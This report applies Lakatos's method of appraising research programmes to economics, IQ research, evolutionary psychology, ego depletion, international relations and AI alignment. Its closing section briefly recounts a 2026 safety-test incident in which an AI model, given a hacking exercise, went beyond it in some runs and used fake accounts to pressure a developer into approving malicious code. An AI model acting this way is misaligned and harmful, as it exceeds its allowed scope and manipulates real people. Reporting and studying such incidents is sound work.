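Two predictions from the IQ debate give some idea of how Meehl's index would perform. Hereditarians predicted an average IQ of 119.9 for the children of men in the highest professions, and Burt reported 120.8. With Meehl's range of 55 to 145, the error is 0.9 points out of 90, and the score is 0.99. Averages vary less than individual scores, but even with a range of 30 points the score would be 0.97. The directional prediction about the children of married cousins gets 0.50, so Burt's unreliable result scores higher. In 1992 Meehl left open whether appraisers should count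 only results that at least two laboratories had obtained. That rule would have excluded Burt's figures until someone else had replicated them.

Some later psychologists have tested real theories in a similar way without using the formula. In 2008 Wayne Velicer and colleagues tested a theory that smokers give up in stages, from not thinking about it to staying off cigarettes. They used the theory to predict how strongly a smoker's stage would be related to each of 15 other measures. They compared the predictions with data from nearly 4,000 smokers, and 11 of the 15 succeeded. Because each prediction was a number, a failed prediction could show how wrong the theory was.

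Witte, Stanciu and Zenker, in *Predicted as observed?* (2022), took up Meehl's idea of comparing a prediction directly with a result, without significance tests. They objected to the usual practice of dividing an effect by the standard deviation, because the theory predicts only the effect. A 5-point gap between prediction and result is a third of a standard deviation if the standard deviation is 15 and half of one if it is 10, although the theory has done equally well in both cases. They tried their own measure of similarity on experiments about precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events, and concluded that the evidence was too weak to support a predicted effect of 0.20 standard deviations. That prediction was itself in the units they had objected to, which suggests that such units are hard to avoid when studies use different scales.

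Serlin and Lapsley's margin has had more success. Since about 2017 the Dutch psychologist Daniël Lakens has encouraged researchers to use equivalence tests, in which they name the smallest effect they would care about and test whether the true effect is smaller than that. The logic is the same as in the example with the average of 10. Researchers mostly use these tests to argue that an effect is negligible. Serlin and Lapsley also wanted to confirm that a theory's number was close enough, and for that psychologists need theories that predict a number.

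## Evolutionary psychology and ego depletion

Serlin and Lapsley had used Lakatos to defend psychology in general. Ketelaar and Ellis (2000) used him to defend one branch, evolutionary psychology, which explains how people think and feel by the problems of survival and reproduction their ancestors faced. Critics had complained for decades that nobody could test such explanations. In 1978 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould likened similar ones in biology to Kipling's *Just So Stories*, fanciful tales of how animals got their features. Ketelaar and Ellis replied in *Are evolutionary explanations unfalsifiable?* that the critics relied on a mistaken view of science taken from Popper, and that the field was progressive by Lakatos's standard.

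### Ketelaar and Ellis's appraisal

Ketelaar and Ellis took the hard core to be the general principles of evolution by natural and sexual selection, as the biologist W. D. Hamilton formulated them in 1964. Hamilton showed that a gene can spread by making its carriers help relatives, who may carry copies of it. A full sister has about an even chance of carrying the same gene, so a gene that leaves its carrier with one fewer child but her sister with three more will tend to spread, because half of three is more than one. Around this core they placed a protective belt with three layers: theories about one area of life, such as choosing a mate, hypotheses drawn from those theories, and finally predictions.

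One line of predictions began with the theory that females choose males partly for their good genes. Women can conceive on only a few days of the month, so some evolutionary psychologists proposed that signs of good genes attract them most on those days. They thought a symmetrical body was one such sign. In 1998 Steven Gangestad and Randy Thornhill asked women to smell 41 T-shirts, each worn by a different man for two nights. Women near the most fertile point of their cycle tended to prefer the shirts of more symmetrical men. Women at other points in the cycle, and women on the pill, had no significant preference.

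Ketelaar and Ellis counted this result in the programme's favour. Hardly anyone would have looked for such a pattern without the theory, so it was novel even on a strict definition. The theory also predicted that the preference would appear in one group of women and be absent in two others, which is riskier than predicting a single difference between two groups.

They also drew examples from research on family violence, where the best-known finding is Martin Daly and Margo Wilson's that stepparents kill young children at many times the rate of genetic parents, and concluded that evolutionary psychology "has the hallmarks of a currently progressive research program". Both men were themselves evolutionary psychologists, so, like Rushton and Jensen, they were appraising their own side.

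### What happened to the ovulation findings

Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable*, endorse the Lakatosian defence. They are sympathisers too, and one of them, David Buss, helped found the field. To show that evolutionary hypotheses can fail, they describe three that they think researchers have refuted. The first is the hypothesis behind the T-shirt study, that women shift their preferences towards signs of good genes when they are fertile.

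In 2014 one team pooled 50 published studies and found small shifts in what women want from short-term partners, while another pooled 58 and found no significant shift. In 2018 two teams published better tests. One followed 584 women and found no link between their hormones and a preference for masculine faces. The other used urine tests to date ovulation in 157 women and found no shift towards masculine men. These tests mostly concerned masculinity, so they leave the result about scent in doubt but don't directly contradict it. In 2023 Gangestad and his colleagues wrote that the early claims had been "too bullish".

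Costello and colleagues think this episode reflects well on the field, because it shows that evolutionary psychologists test their ideas and give some of them up. The episode does answer the charge that these ideas can't be tested. But an appraiser who counted the ovulation studies as confirmations in 2000 has to subtract them now, as with Burt's figures in the IQ debate.

Their example of a good repair is less convincing than they think. In 1990 Buss and a colleague predicted that women could always hurt a rival by spreading rumours that she was promiscuous. Later research suggested that the tactic works when men want a wife but may backfire when they want a brief affair. The revised theory fits the evidence better, but under Lakatos's rules that alone does not count as progress.

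### Objections to the hard core

*Psychological Inquiry* printed commentaries with the article. Heidelberg University's reading list for a discussion of the controversy, *Literatur Evolutionspsychologie Debatte 2000* (2002), includes ten of them. Harmon Holcomb titled his "Lakatos meets evolutionary psychology, or does he?" Several commentators thought the hard core left out too much evolutionary biology. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wanted more attention to sexual selection. He also doubted that evolution gives everyone much the same mind, because traits that help to attract mates, such as the peacock's tail, vary widely between individuals. Linnda Caporael and Marilynn Brewer wanted to include selection between groups.

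In *Evolutionary Psychology* (2002), the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and the population geneticist Marcus Feldman argued that Hamilton's theory is a special-purpose model, reliable when selection is weak, and that few geneticists would call it the core of their subject. In some cases it predicts that only altruists will survive, whereas an exact calculation shows altruists and selfish individuals coexisting. They also took up Robert Richardson's objection that evolutionary psychologists assume evolution finds the best solution to each problem. Ketelaar and Ellis had denied this, but Lloyd and Feldman answered that the assumption is built into Hamilton's theory. Ellis and Ketelaar replied the same year in *Clarifying the foundations of evolutionary psychology*.

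If Lloyd and Feldman are right, evolutionary psychologists cannot simply rely on evolutionary theory's standing in biology, because biologists support something broader. But broadening the core creates another difficulty. Egeland (2022) pointed out in *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science* that if the core is natural selection itself, the programme also includes molecular research on insects and the work of Gould, one of the field's fiercest critics. Tooby and Cosmides, two of the field's founders, had proposed a narrower core, which includes the claim that the mind consists of many specialised programs, but many people who study the evolution of behaviour reject that claim. Egeland concluded that the field has no single programme, although he thought it had produced many interesting discoveries. Hoover had met the same difficulty with the new classical economists.

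The broad core is also very hard to refute. Ketelaar and Ellis stressed that evolutionary psychologists propose competing hypotheses within one framework, and they were right that this produces real tests, but the framework is credited whichever hypothesis succeeds. *Components of Evolutionary Psychology are Falsifiable*, a commentary on Costello and colleagues, similarly objects that Lakatos's scheme shields the field's core assumptions, although most human behaviour probably needs no evolutionary explanation. Testing the core would require evidence about the past that does not come from the behaviour being explained. Richardson later argued in a book that such evidence is missing for human psychology. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Evolutionary Psychology as Maladapted Psychology* summarises his argument, researchers lack independent information about what ancestral populations were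 like and which pressures acted on them.

Some evolutionary psychologists were also uneasy. McCullough (2014) said in a talk, *Two Cheers For Falsification*, that his field had moved away from falsification more than it should have. That year he and Evan Carter published a paper reanalysing the evidence for ego depletion, a theory from another part of psychology that had looked more successful than almost any programme in this history.

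### Ego depletion up to 2010

In 1998 Roy Baumeister and three colleagues proposed that all acts of self-control draw on one limited resource, which runs down with use. They called the resulting state ego depletion. In their first experiment, 67 hungry students came to a laboratory that smelled of freshly baked chocolate biscuits. Some had to eat radishes and leave the biscuits alone, some could eat the biscuits, and a third group had no food. All then worked on a tracing puzzle that, unknown to them, had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes on average, compared with 19 minutes for the biscuit eaters and 21 for the group without food.

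Other psychologists soon reported the effect after people had suppressed their emotions, controlled their thoughts or made a series of choices. Baumeister compared self-control to a muscle, which tires with use and grows stronger with training, and several studies reported that a few weeks of practice helped. In 2007 Matthew Gailliot, Baumeister and others identified the resource with glucose, the sugar that fuels the brain. They reported that self-control lowered blood glucose, and that lemonade with sugar restored performance but lemonade with a sugar substitute did not.

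In 2010 Martin Hagger and three colleagues combined 198 published tests of ego depletion, which had 10,782 participants in total. The average effect was 0.62 standard deviations, so a typical depleted participant does worse than about 73% of the comparison group. The effect varied little with the kind of task or the laboratory that ran the study.

### An appraisal made in 2010

Nobody seems to have appraised ego depletion by Lakatos's method that year. The following appraisal is this report's own, and it uses only what psychologists had published by the end of 2010.

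The hard core is that acts of self-control draw on one limited resource. The positive heuristic is to look for more acts that use it, ways to restore or enlarge it, and its physical basis. The main prediction was that one self-control task would impair performance on a second a few minutes later. This was novel in the sense that rival theories ruled it out. If self-control were a skill, the first task should hardly affect the second, and if the first task put people in a disciplined frame of mind, it should help. The work on training and glucose followed from the positive heuristic, so it was not ad hoc, and both lines of research had produced confirmed predictions.

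Meehl's crud factor is little threat here because researchers randomly assigned people to groups. The appraiser would have called the programme progressive, with better grounds for that verdict than Blaug or Weintraub had for theirs.

Two warning signs appeared in 2010. Robert Kurzban, another evolutionary psychologist, argued that the glucose account made no physiological sense. The brain uses about a quarter of a kilocalorie per minute, so if a hard task raises that by 1%, five minutes of self-control use about an extra hundredth of a kilocalorie. Veronika Job and colleagues found that people who believed willpower was unlimited showed no depletion. Under Lakatos's rules, Baumeister could still keep his research programme. He could drop glucose but keep the idea of a limited resource, and he could add beliefs about willpower to the protective belt.

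The more serious warning was in the meta-analysis. Hagger's team had included only published studies, and the average test had about 54 participants, 27 per group. In groups that small, a difference must reach about 0.55 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is zero and journals publish only significant results in the predicted direction, the published effects will still average about 0.65, very close to what Hagger's team found.

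Selective publication alone is not a plausible explanation, because researchers would have to run about 40 studies to get each publishable one. But they could also choose among several outcomes or ways of analysing their data. In 2011 Joseph Simmons and colleagues calculated that four common choices of this kind, used together, raise the rate of false positives from 5% to about 61%. Such false positives would be what Lakatos called phoney corroborations, and an appraiser who only counted successes could not have detected them. They arise differently from the crud that worried Meehl.

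### Shared tests

Carter and McCullough looked for missing studies in 2014 by examining how the effect changed with study size. With 20 people in each group, an effect must reach about 0.64 to be significant, but with 200 it need only reach about 0.20. If journals prefer significant results, small studies will therefore report the largest effects. Carter and McCullough extrapolated the trend in Hagger's data to an imaginary study with no sampling error and found an effect indistinguishable from zero. Michael Inzlicht, who had published on ego depletion, and two colleagues argued that such corrections could not settle the matter on their own, since they depend on assumptions about which studies went missing.

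Hagger, who had led the favourable meta-analysis, also led the first large replication, published in 2016. Every laboratory used the same computer tasks. Participants pressed a key when a word contained the letter *e*, and those in the depletion group had to hold back if another vowel was close to it. All participants then had to pick out the digit that differed from the other two in a set of three. The organisers fixed the analysis in advance and reported every laboratory's result.

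| Study | Laboratories | Participants | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2010 (meta-analysis) | 198 separate tests | 10,782 | 0.62 |
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |

The 2016 effect was not significantly different from zero. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, his long-standing collaborator, replied that the computer task was a poor way to deplete self-control. In the original version, people first spent several minutes crossing out every *e*, which gave them a habit to resist, and the new version left that stage out. The organisers had consulted Baumeister about the protocol but, according to him and Vohs, turned down the tasks he preferred.

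This objection is reasonable, and it led to a better test. Vohs herself led the replication published in 2021, in which each laboratory used one of two procedures chosen to represent the theory well. The effect was again close to zero. The data were about four times as probable if there was no effect as if there was the modest effect the team considered plausible. When the team included the participants its rules had excluded, the effect was 0.08 and significant. Junhua Dang's team, which used tasks that involved naming ink colours and looking away from a flash, also found a significant effect, of 0.10. So depletion may be real, but at about a sixth of the size the published studies had suggested, or less. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.10 would take about 1,600 people in each group, and the typical early study had 27.

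In 2016 Inzlicht wrote that he had lost confidence in ego depletion, an effect he had studied for years. The shared test persuaded him, though the statistical corrections had not. Baumeister did not change his mind, and in 2024 he and three colleagues wrote that the effect's replicability was now well established. They recommended longer and more demanding first tasks, and described depletion mainly as people saving their remaining energy, and less as people running out of it.

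Lakatos's rules allow this response. As the psychologist Mark Rubin pointed out in 2025, researchers who follow them may set failed replications aside for a time or use them to develop the theory. The change is progressive if longer tasks produce effects that the old theory did not predict and other laboratories confirm them. Some evidence supports it. In 2024 Erica Ordali and colleagues in Italy reported that people who had spent 45 minutes on tasks requiring self-control behaved less cooperatively in economic games and showed sleep-like activity in the front of the brain. But it was already well known that many people perform worse after 45 minutes of hard mental work. The revision also gives up much of what made the 1998 claim surprising, since the students had resisted the biscuits for only about five minutes.

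An appraiser in 2010 would have done better to ask for one shared test of ego depletion than to count 198 separate ones. The shared tests were persuasive because the theory's supporters helped run them and had agreed beforehand on what would count as a failure. Evolutionary psychologists disagreed about ovulation for longer, partly because each laboratory chose its own measures. Nobody seems to have run a shared test of this kind on the T-shirt result that Ketelaar and Ellis credited in 2000.

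## Why the verdicts were so often inconclusive

Most appraisals made since 1972 either started arguments that nobody settled or were weakened by later evidence. The table compares ten of them. The entry for ego depletion gives the verdict that Lakatos's rules supported in 2010, although nobody published it at the time.

| Programme (appraiser) | Hard core agreed? | Rival measured too? | Sense of novelty | Verdict | How it has fared |
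|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of the firm (Latsis, 1972) | Not disputed | No, only recommended | Verdict holds only on a strict sense | Degenerating | Monopolistic competition revived from 1977 |
| Trade theory (de Marchi, 1976) | Boundary unclear | No | Few novel facts named | Progressive | Later tests went both ways |
| Keynesian economics (Blaug, 1976) | Not disputed | Yes, informally | Several, disputed | Progressive | Better for the multiplier than for unemployment |
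| Monetarism (Cross, 1982) | Not disputed | No | Observations the theory rules out | Progressive to 1973, then degenerating | Later years disputed |
| Rational expectations (Maddock, 1984) | Disputed | No | Unsettled, according to Hands | Progressive | Main prediction already in doubt |
| General equilibrium (Weintraub, 1985–88) | Disputed | No | Unsettled, according to Hands | Progressive | Blaug and Salanti disagreed |
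| IQ differences (Urbach, 1974) | Disputed | Yes | Facts the rival had no reason to expect | Hereditarians progressive, environmentalists degenerating | Burt's data discredited; Flynn's gains weakened the claim about groups |
| Black–white IQ gap (Rushton and Jensen, 2005) | Disputed | Yes | Overall fit to ten kinds of evidence | For the hereditarians | Critics disputed the choice of data |
| Evolutionary psychology (Ketelaar and Ellis, 2000) | Disputed | No | Strict, for the T-shirt study | Progressive | Most ovulation findings failed |
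| Ego depletion (evidence of 2010) | Not disputed | In part | Facts that rivals ruled out | Progressive | Shared tests found almost no effect |

Nine of the ten rows contain a favourable verdict. Only Latsis's verdict was wholly unfavourable, and within five years economists had revived the model he criticised.

### Testing the explanations

Critics disputed the hard core in half of these cases, but the verdicts on programmes with an undisputed core held up no better. The two clearest reversals, on the theory of the firm and on ego depletion, both involved undisputed cores, probably because a clear core makes a reversal easy to recognise. Latsis had listed his core, so anyone could check that the 1977 model kept it, but Weintraub and his critics could not agree on which successes belonged to general equilibrium theory. Disputed cores explain why some arguments went on so long, but not why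 verdicts turned out to be wrong.

The several meanings of "novel" caused the most trouble in economics, where Blaug's verdict on Keynes and Latsis's on monopolistic competition both change with the definition. The definition mattered much less in psychology. The T-shirt result met a strict definition, and ego depletion contradicted what two rival theories implied, so an appraiser who had chosen a demanding definition in advance would still have credited both.

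Economists and psychologists also tend to predict only the direction of an effect. Hands thought this produced well-confirmed theories that carry little information. Sargent and Wallace made a more exact prediction, that a known monetary rule would have no effect on employment, and Mishkin had evidence against it within seven years. Baumeister's prediction that people would do worse on a second task survived for eighteen years. If he had predicted an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, one study with 200 people in each group would almost certainly have either detected it or cast serious doubt on the theory. Predictions of direction can still fail if researchers test many of them at once, as Leamer and his colleagues did for trade theory in 1987.

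Mäki complained that few appraisers followed Lakatos's recommendation to compare rival programmes. The table supports this, but the comparisons that were made settled little. A comparison depends on how well the appraiser describes each side. To have two programmes to compare, Urbach gave the environmentalists a core that left no room for genes, a position few of Jensen's critics would now accept. At the Capri conference, Morgan compared two approaches to econometrics and could not explain in Lakatos's terms why one had declined.

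Lakatos set no time limit for a programme to recover, and this affects every row. He wrote that an opponent who is far behind "may still stage a comeback", which *Beyond Lakatos* (Abe, 2010) quotes to show that he thought no programme's defeat inevitable. Verdicts reached by his method are therefore very hard to refute. For example, Latsis could have been right that the theory of the firm was degenerating in 1972, even though it recovered in 1977. Mäki added that Lakatos left open how serious a programme's failures may become before scientists should give it up.

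A fixed time limit would not have solved the problem. If economists had given general equilibrium theory ten years from the existence proofs of 1954 to produce a confirmed novel fact, they would have abandoned it before Scarf published his method for computing prices in 1967. Monopolistic competition would have needed more than forty years. With a limit long enough to protect both, economists would hardly ever have abandoned a programme.

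According to Abe, the philosopher Ian Hacking concluded that Lakatos had given a way to sort past sequences of theories but no help in choosing between present ones. Vint used the method in much this way for the wages fund. On Hacking's reading, most of the appraisers in the table wanted help with present theories that the method could not give, although Lakatos did say that scientists should in principle leave degenerating programmes.

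An appraiser's stake in the result only partly explains the inconclusive verdicts. Rushton and Jensen, and Ketelaar and Ellis, judged their own side favourably, but part of Urbach's verdict has also fared badly, and he was a philosopher with no psychological theory to defend. A stake does affect which evidence an appraiser chooses, as Nisbett complained of Rushton and Jensen, and it gives opponents a reason to ignore the result. But committed supporters of ego depletion helped organise its shared replications, the most persuasive tests in the table.

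### When a test changes the economy

Physicists seldom meet the difficulty that Hands raised about monetarism, that a test may alter the expectations it takes for granted.

Suppose people expect stable prices, and a central bank lets the money supply grow by 10% in a year when output grows by 2%. Businesses do not expect the inflation and are slow to adjust, so prices rise by only 3%. Economists publish the result, and workers and shopkeepers learn what rapid growth in money leads to. When the bank does this again, they raise wages and prices at once, and prices rise by 8%. Both tests were sound, but the first changed what people expected, so the results differ and a monetarist and a critic can each cite the one they prefer.

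The same thing can happen on a larger scale when a government acts on a theory. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, warned that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. Several governments adopted targets for the money supply in the following years, which may partly explain why the demand for money seemed to become unstable. Some of the degeneration that Cross found in monetarism after 1973 may therefore have resulted from its influence on policy. Banks were also facing new competition and offering new kinds of account, so nobody can say how much the targets contributed.

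Feedback can also make a theory look better, as when traders who used the Black–Scholes formula moved option prices towards it. In either case, an appraiser who counts successes is partly measuring how many people believed the theory. This problem mainly affects the rows on monetarism and rational expectations. Analysing the American trade figures of 1947 did not change them, and what Burt wrote about children's fathers did not affect the children's scores in 1961.

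### Mäki's five criticisms

In 2006 Mäki listed five objections that people had made to Lakatos's method as a way of judging economics:

1. Economic theories have no stable hard core or positive heuristic that an appraiser can easily identify.
2. Economists do not actively produce novel predictions.
3. The method leaves no room for ordinary inductive support, in which evidence that agrees with a theory makes it more credible.
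4. It gives no systematic place to social institutions and their history.
5. It does not explain how predicting novel facts brings a theory closer to the truth.

He thought the last three were more obviously serious. According to the first two, economics lacks something the method needs, while according to the others, the method misses something important about economics. Mäki thought some critics had exaggerated the trouble with hard cores, because every account of science simplifies and some assumptions in any field are more stable than others. He compared Lakatos to Alfred Marshall, who treated some things as fixed in the short run in order to study the rest. The simplification has to be judged case by case, and it was good enough for four of the ten in the table.

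The IQ debate shows the problem with ignoring inductive support. After Burt's figures for separated twins became unusable, the hereditarian claim survived because Shields and Bouchard had reported similar figures. On a strict reading of Lakatos, a repeated result is not a novel fact, so their studies would not count in the programme's favour, although most scientists would say they mattered a great deal.

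Of Mäki's criticisms, the table best supports the fourth, although he was writing about economics and the best evidence comes from psychology. He argued that incentives, rules and publishing habits shape how scientists create and judge programmes, so an appraisal is reliable only if these are sound. Three verdicts in the table relied on successes that later turned out to be unreliable. Burt's figures went unchallenged for years, and journals published far too many positive results on ovulation and ego depletion. None of the earlier explanations covers this problem. Economists mostly disagreed about which successes to count, whereas appraisers in psychology counted some results that were false.

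Lakatos began with successful predictions and assumed that they would bring scientists nearer the truth. Mäki wanted to reverse this order. He would first ask what it would mean for a model to be true, for example that it describes a mechanism that really operates, and then treat successful prediction as one sign of this. That is a more sensible account of what appraisal is for, but it does not make appraisal much easier, since an appraiser still has only the signs to work with. Mäki wanted economists to keep judging theories, and he warned that some scholars of institutions had gone too far in giving this up.

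### The marginalist revolution in Lakatos's terms

Lakatos accepted that his method should face its own test. Hands explained in *The Methodology of Economic Research Programmes* that Lakatos proposed to treat each theory of scientific method as a programme for writing the history of science, and then to compare the results. Kőhegyi (2012), in *Rational deconstruction of rational reconstruction*, did something similar with a history of the marginalist revolution, which began in the 1870s when William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras started to explain prices by the extra satisfaction, or utility, that people get from one more unit of a good.

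The historian Philip Mirowski had argued in 1984 that these economists, apart from Menger, copied the physics of energy. In his analogy, the quantity of a good corresponds to the distance an object moves, its price to a force, and utility to potential energy. Spending is price times quantity, just as work is force times distance. Mirowski thought this explained why economists took up this kind of mathematics when they did, and why they reached such similar theories independently in different countries.

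In physics, an object's potential and kinetic energy add up to a constant if no energy leaks away. Mirowski matched kinetic energy with spending, so the economists should have held that utility plus spending is constant. None of them did, and it would have made little sense, because satisfaction and money are different kinds of thing and cannot be added. Mirowski concluded that they had not properly understood the physics. Irving Fisher, an American economist with good scientific training, had listed matching terms in mechanics and economics, but his list did not mention conservation. Mirowski added four items, including conservation, and wrote that Fisher had avoided the subject.

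Kőhegyi restated this history as a research programme whose hard core is the influence of the energy metaphor. When an economist's writings do not fit the core, the historian has to call them a mistake and move them to what Lakatos called external history, the social and psychological matters he put in footnotes. The more economists the historian studies, the more mistakes turn up and the less the programme explains, so it degenerates by Lakatos's standard. Kőhegyi thought it wrong to say that Fisher had failed at something he was not trying to do, since Fisher's comparisons are coherent without a conservation law.

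Kőhegyi also compared Mirowski's history with Blaug's, in which marginalism developed gradually out of older ideas and centred on the principle of maximisation. There, Menger and Marshall are important and the physics goes into the footnotes. Choosing between the two histories means deciding which facts matter more, and the answer is different in each history.

Kőhegyi called these results contradictions, which is too strong. Mirowski did not describe himself as a Lakatosian, and Kőhegyi supplied the hard core. A defender of the method could say it worked well because it exposed a history that had to correct its own sources. The problem of ranking facts is harder to answer, and it also applies to the table's last column. An economist who thinks the trade models built on monopolistic competition only redescribed known facts would record Latsis's verdict as a success.

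### Bad method or unproductive fields?

Most of the verdicts in the table are favourable, which counts against the defence that Lakatos's method worked and these fields rarely make progress. Hands did write in 1993 that economics would look "almost as dismal" by Lakatos's standard as by Popper's. He saw this as a fault in the standard, whereas Blaug blamed economists for neglecting testing. Hausman (2023), in *Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos*, accepts that economists seldom practise the falsification they preach, though he disagrees with Blaug about where the problem lies. The defence works only if the appraisers were too lenient about novelty. That is plausible for several of the economists among them, but a strict appraiser would also have approved of ego depletion.

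Another defence is that people used the method outside its intended range. Lakatos meant it for what he called mature science, and he doubted that social psychologists had genuine programmes. But he recruited economists for Nafplion, so he evidently thought economics was worth trying. The defence would also explain nothing if people called a field immature whenever the method failed there.

An experiment could distinguish these readings. Several appraisers would independently judge the same research programmes, half from economics and psychology and half from chemistry or genetics. Using one written definition of novelty and each programme's record up to a certain date, they would identify its hard core and judge it progressive or degenerating. The organisers would then check what happened to each programme afterwards. If the method is sound and the social sciences are unproductive, the appraisers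 should agree in both halves, rate economics and psychology mostly poorly, and be right about which programmes last. If the method only suits mature sciences, they should agree about chemistry and disagree about economics. If they disagree about chemistry as well, or their verdicts there predict nothing, the fault is in the method.

Meehl's plan to score a random sample of textbook theories came closest to this design. The existing disagreements, such as Blaug's with Hands and with Weintraub, look more like the result of using a method outside its range, but this is weak evidence because these economists did not start from a shared definition. Ego depletion fits neither defence very well. The programme had a clear core and plan, so appraisers would probably have agreed about it in 2010, but they would have been wrong because the published record was wrong.

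### A check on international relations

Scholars of international relations have also used Lakatos heavily, but none of the ten cases comes from their field. If the pattern is general, their appraisals should have led to disputes over the boundaries of programmes and the meaning of novelty, favoured the appraiser's own side, and ended without a settled result.

The main dispute concerned realism, the view that states compete for power and security because no government stands above them. In 1997 John Vasquez judged its modern version, neorealism, to be degenerating. Elman and Elman (1997), in *Lakatos and Neorealism*, replied that he had misstated Lakatos's criteria and confused the whole programme with one proposition, that states commonly balance against a powerful rival. Hoover had already raised the question of what belongs to a programme in the case of the new classical economists.

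Colin and Miriam Elman then organised a conference that led to *Progress in international relations theory* (Elman and Elman 2003), a volume of about 500 pages. Its contributors appraised several versions of realism and liberalism, research on international institutions, and "operational code analysis", the study of political leaders' beliefs. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, wrote the foreword. According to Abe, Waltz thought Lakatos had chosen the wrong thing to appraise, because programmes usually grow up around a powerful theory and somebody must judge that theory first.

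*Liberal International Relations Theory* (Moravcsik 2003) is the volume's appraisal of liberalism, the programme Moravcsik worked in. He gave it three core assumptions: individuals and groups in society are the basic actors, governments represent some of them better than others, and what states want determines how they behave towards each other. His appraisal was better than most of the economists' because he stated his definitions of novelty, applied three of them separately, and compared liberalism with realism.

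Moravcsik argued that liberalism passes even the strictest definition of a novel fact, under which only previously unknown facts count. In 1795, when there were only a handful of republics, Immanuel Kant predicted that they would live in peace with one another. Realists had mostly built their theory from wars and alliances they already knew about. Moravcsik preferred to ask whether the rival theory also predicts the fact. Realists cannot easily explain, for instance, why the United States worries more about a few North Korean nuclear weapons than about Britain's larger arsenal. He judged realism to be degenerating because realists now dealt with such cases by borrowing liberal ideas that contradict realism's core.

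The editors, whom Moravcsik considered realists, disagreed with him about novelty. By his account, they thought the strictest definition would exclude almost all social behaviour. They preferred to ask whether the theorist had used the fact to build the theory, but admitted that this depends on private knowledge of how the theorist worked.

Moravcsik then argued against relying on the method at all, "very reluctantly", he wrote, "given how well my favored theory has performed". He objected that it encourages contests between single-cause theories that only one can win, when it is often more useful to find out where each theory applies or to combine them. He said that most of the other contributors were sceptical too, as many participants at Capri had been.

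*Theory is dead, long live theory* (Lake 2013) argued that the great debates between schools had resolved nothing and had turned theories into faiths. Lake welcomed a move to "mid-level" theories of particular problems. One of his examples is open economy politics, which explains a country's economic policies by who gains and loses from them. Some of its members use the Heckscher–Ohlin theory to work out whether workers and owners of capital will want free trade. The theory assumes that people's opinions follow their economic position. Lake granted that they often do not, but still called this work progressive. This is a charitable use of the word, since the assumption is fundamental to the approach.

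Lake's other example, research on why democracies rarely fight each other, is much closer to what Lakatos wanted. By 1989 scholars regarded this peace as almost an established law, but they explained it in different ways. Some thought that democracies respect each other, and others that voters and legislatures restrain leaders or reveal leaders' intentions to opponents. All the theories had been designed to explain this peace, so it could not show which was right. Scholars therefore worked out what else each theory implied. They predicted and then found that democracies win more of the wars they fight, fight shorter wars and suffer fewer losses. According to Lake, most scholars came to favour the theories about voters and legislatures, which had predicted more of these new facts.

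Critics attribute the democratic peace to market economies, or to the Cold War, when most democracies were allies. Lake reports that defenders reply that neither explanation accounts for the additional facts, but he was not a neutral judge, since he had published some of the predictions himself. Moravcsik counted the democratic peace as a success for liberalism, while Lake thought it fitted poorly into any of the established schools.

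## What the record predicts for AI alignment research

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. It has a shorter history and less settled divisions than international relations, whose scholars at least had well-known schools to compare.

Most alignment research now concerns large language models. Developers first train these models to predict text, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Many models also work as agents, running programs and using websites to complete tasks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the testers had left its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting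 incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one run it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code.

Several lines of research aim to prevent such behaviour. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes internally. Others change how developers train models, build systems to monitor agents at work, or design evaluations, which test how a model behaves. Funders and researchers have to choose between these lines now, so a reliable way to tell which are progressive would be very useful.

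### Earlier appraisals of AI research

Nobody seems to have published a careful Lakatosian appraisal of alignment research, but several people have applied Lakatos's ideas to neighbouring work. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) compares his research programmes with types of machine-learning model, such as neural networks. Researchers committed to one type respond to a failure by adjusting settings within it, much as members of a programme revise the protective belt. The paper also argues that a successful type changes how researchers judge the others. As neural networks became popular, researchers gave more weight to tests with plentiful data and computing power, the conditions that suit neural networks best.

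*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) appraises the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain and judges it highly progressive. Many of the people who wrote it build such models. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, and his colleagues argued the same year that a network can predict brain recordings well and still recognise objects quite differently from people, for example by texture instead of shape. If they are right, many of the programme's successes were too easy to achieve to be good evidence of progress.

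A third appraisal concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In 2026 an independent researcher argued on an online forum that optimists about it belong to a degenerating programme, because they weaken the definition whenever a system disappoints them. The researcher rated the sceptics' programme higher and a third programme, the researcher's own, highest, counting all five of its predictions as confirmed. One was that AI would stay poor at truly unfamiliar problems. The evidence was that leading models had scored about 1% on a set of visual puzzles in early 2025, but the best scores passed 50% before the end of that year.

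So in two of the three cases the appraisers favoured a programme of their own, as Ketelaar and Ellis had done.

### Agendas that change before anyone can judge them

Alignment researchers may not stay with a research programme long enough to argue, as economists did, about which theories belong to it. An online index compiled in 2023 was meant to list every line of alignment work that at least one person was pursuing. It grouped the work into understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to do the research, and theory. One of the compilers remarked that the live agendas had changed completely in five years. They also complained that the field had "nearly no ratchet", because people did not know what others had abandoned or why.

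Interpretability research shows how hard it is to judge such changes. Mechanistic interpretability, its most ambitious branch, aims to reverse-engineer a network, as a programmer might recover the source code of a compiled program. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from this aim to problems it could attack directly, and would measure progress with experiments. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, where his team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

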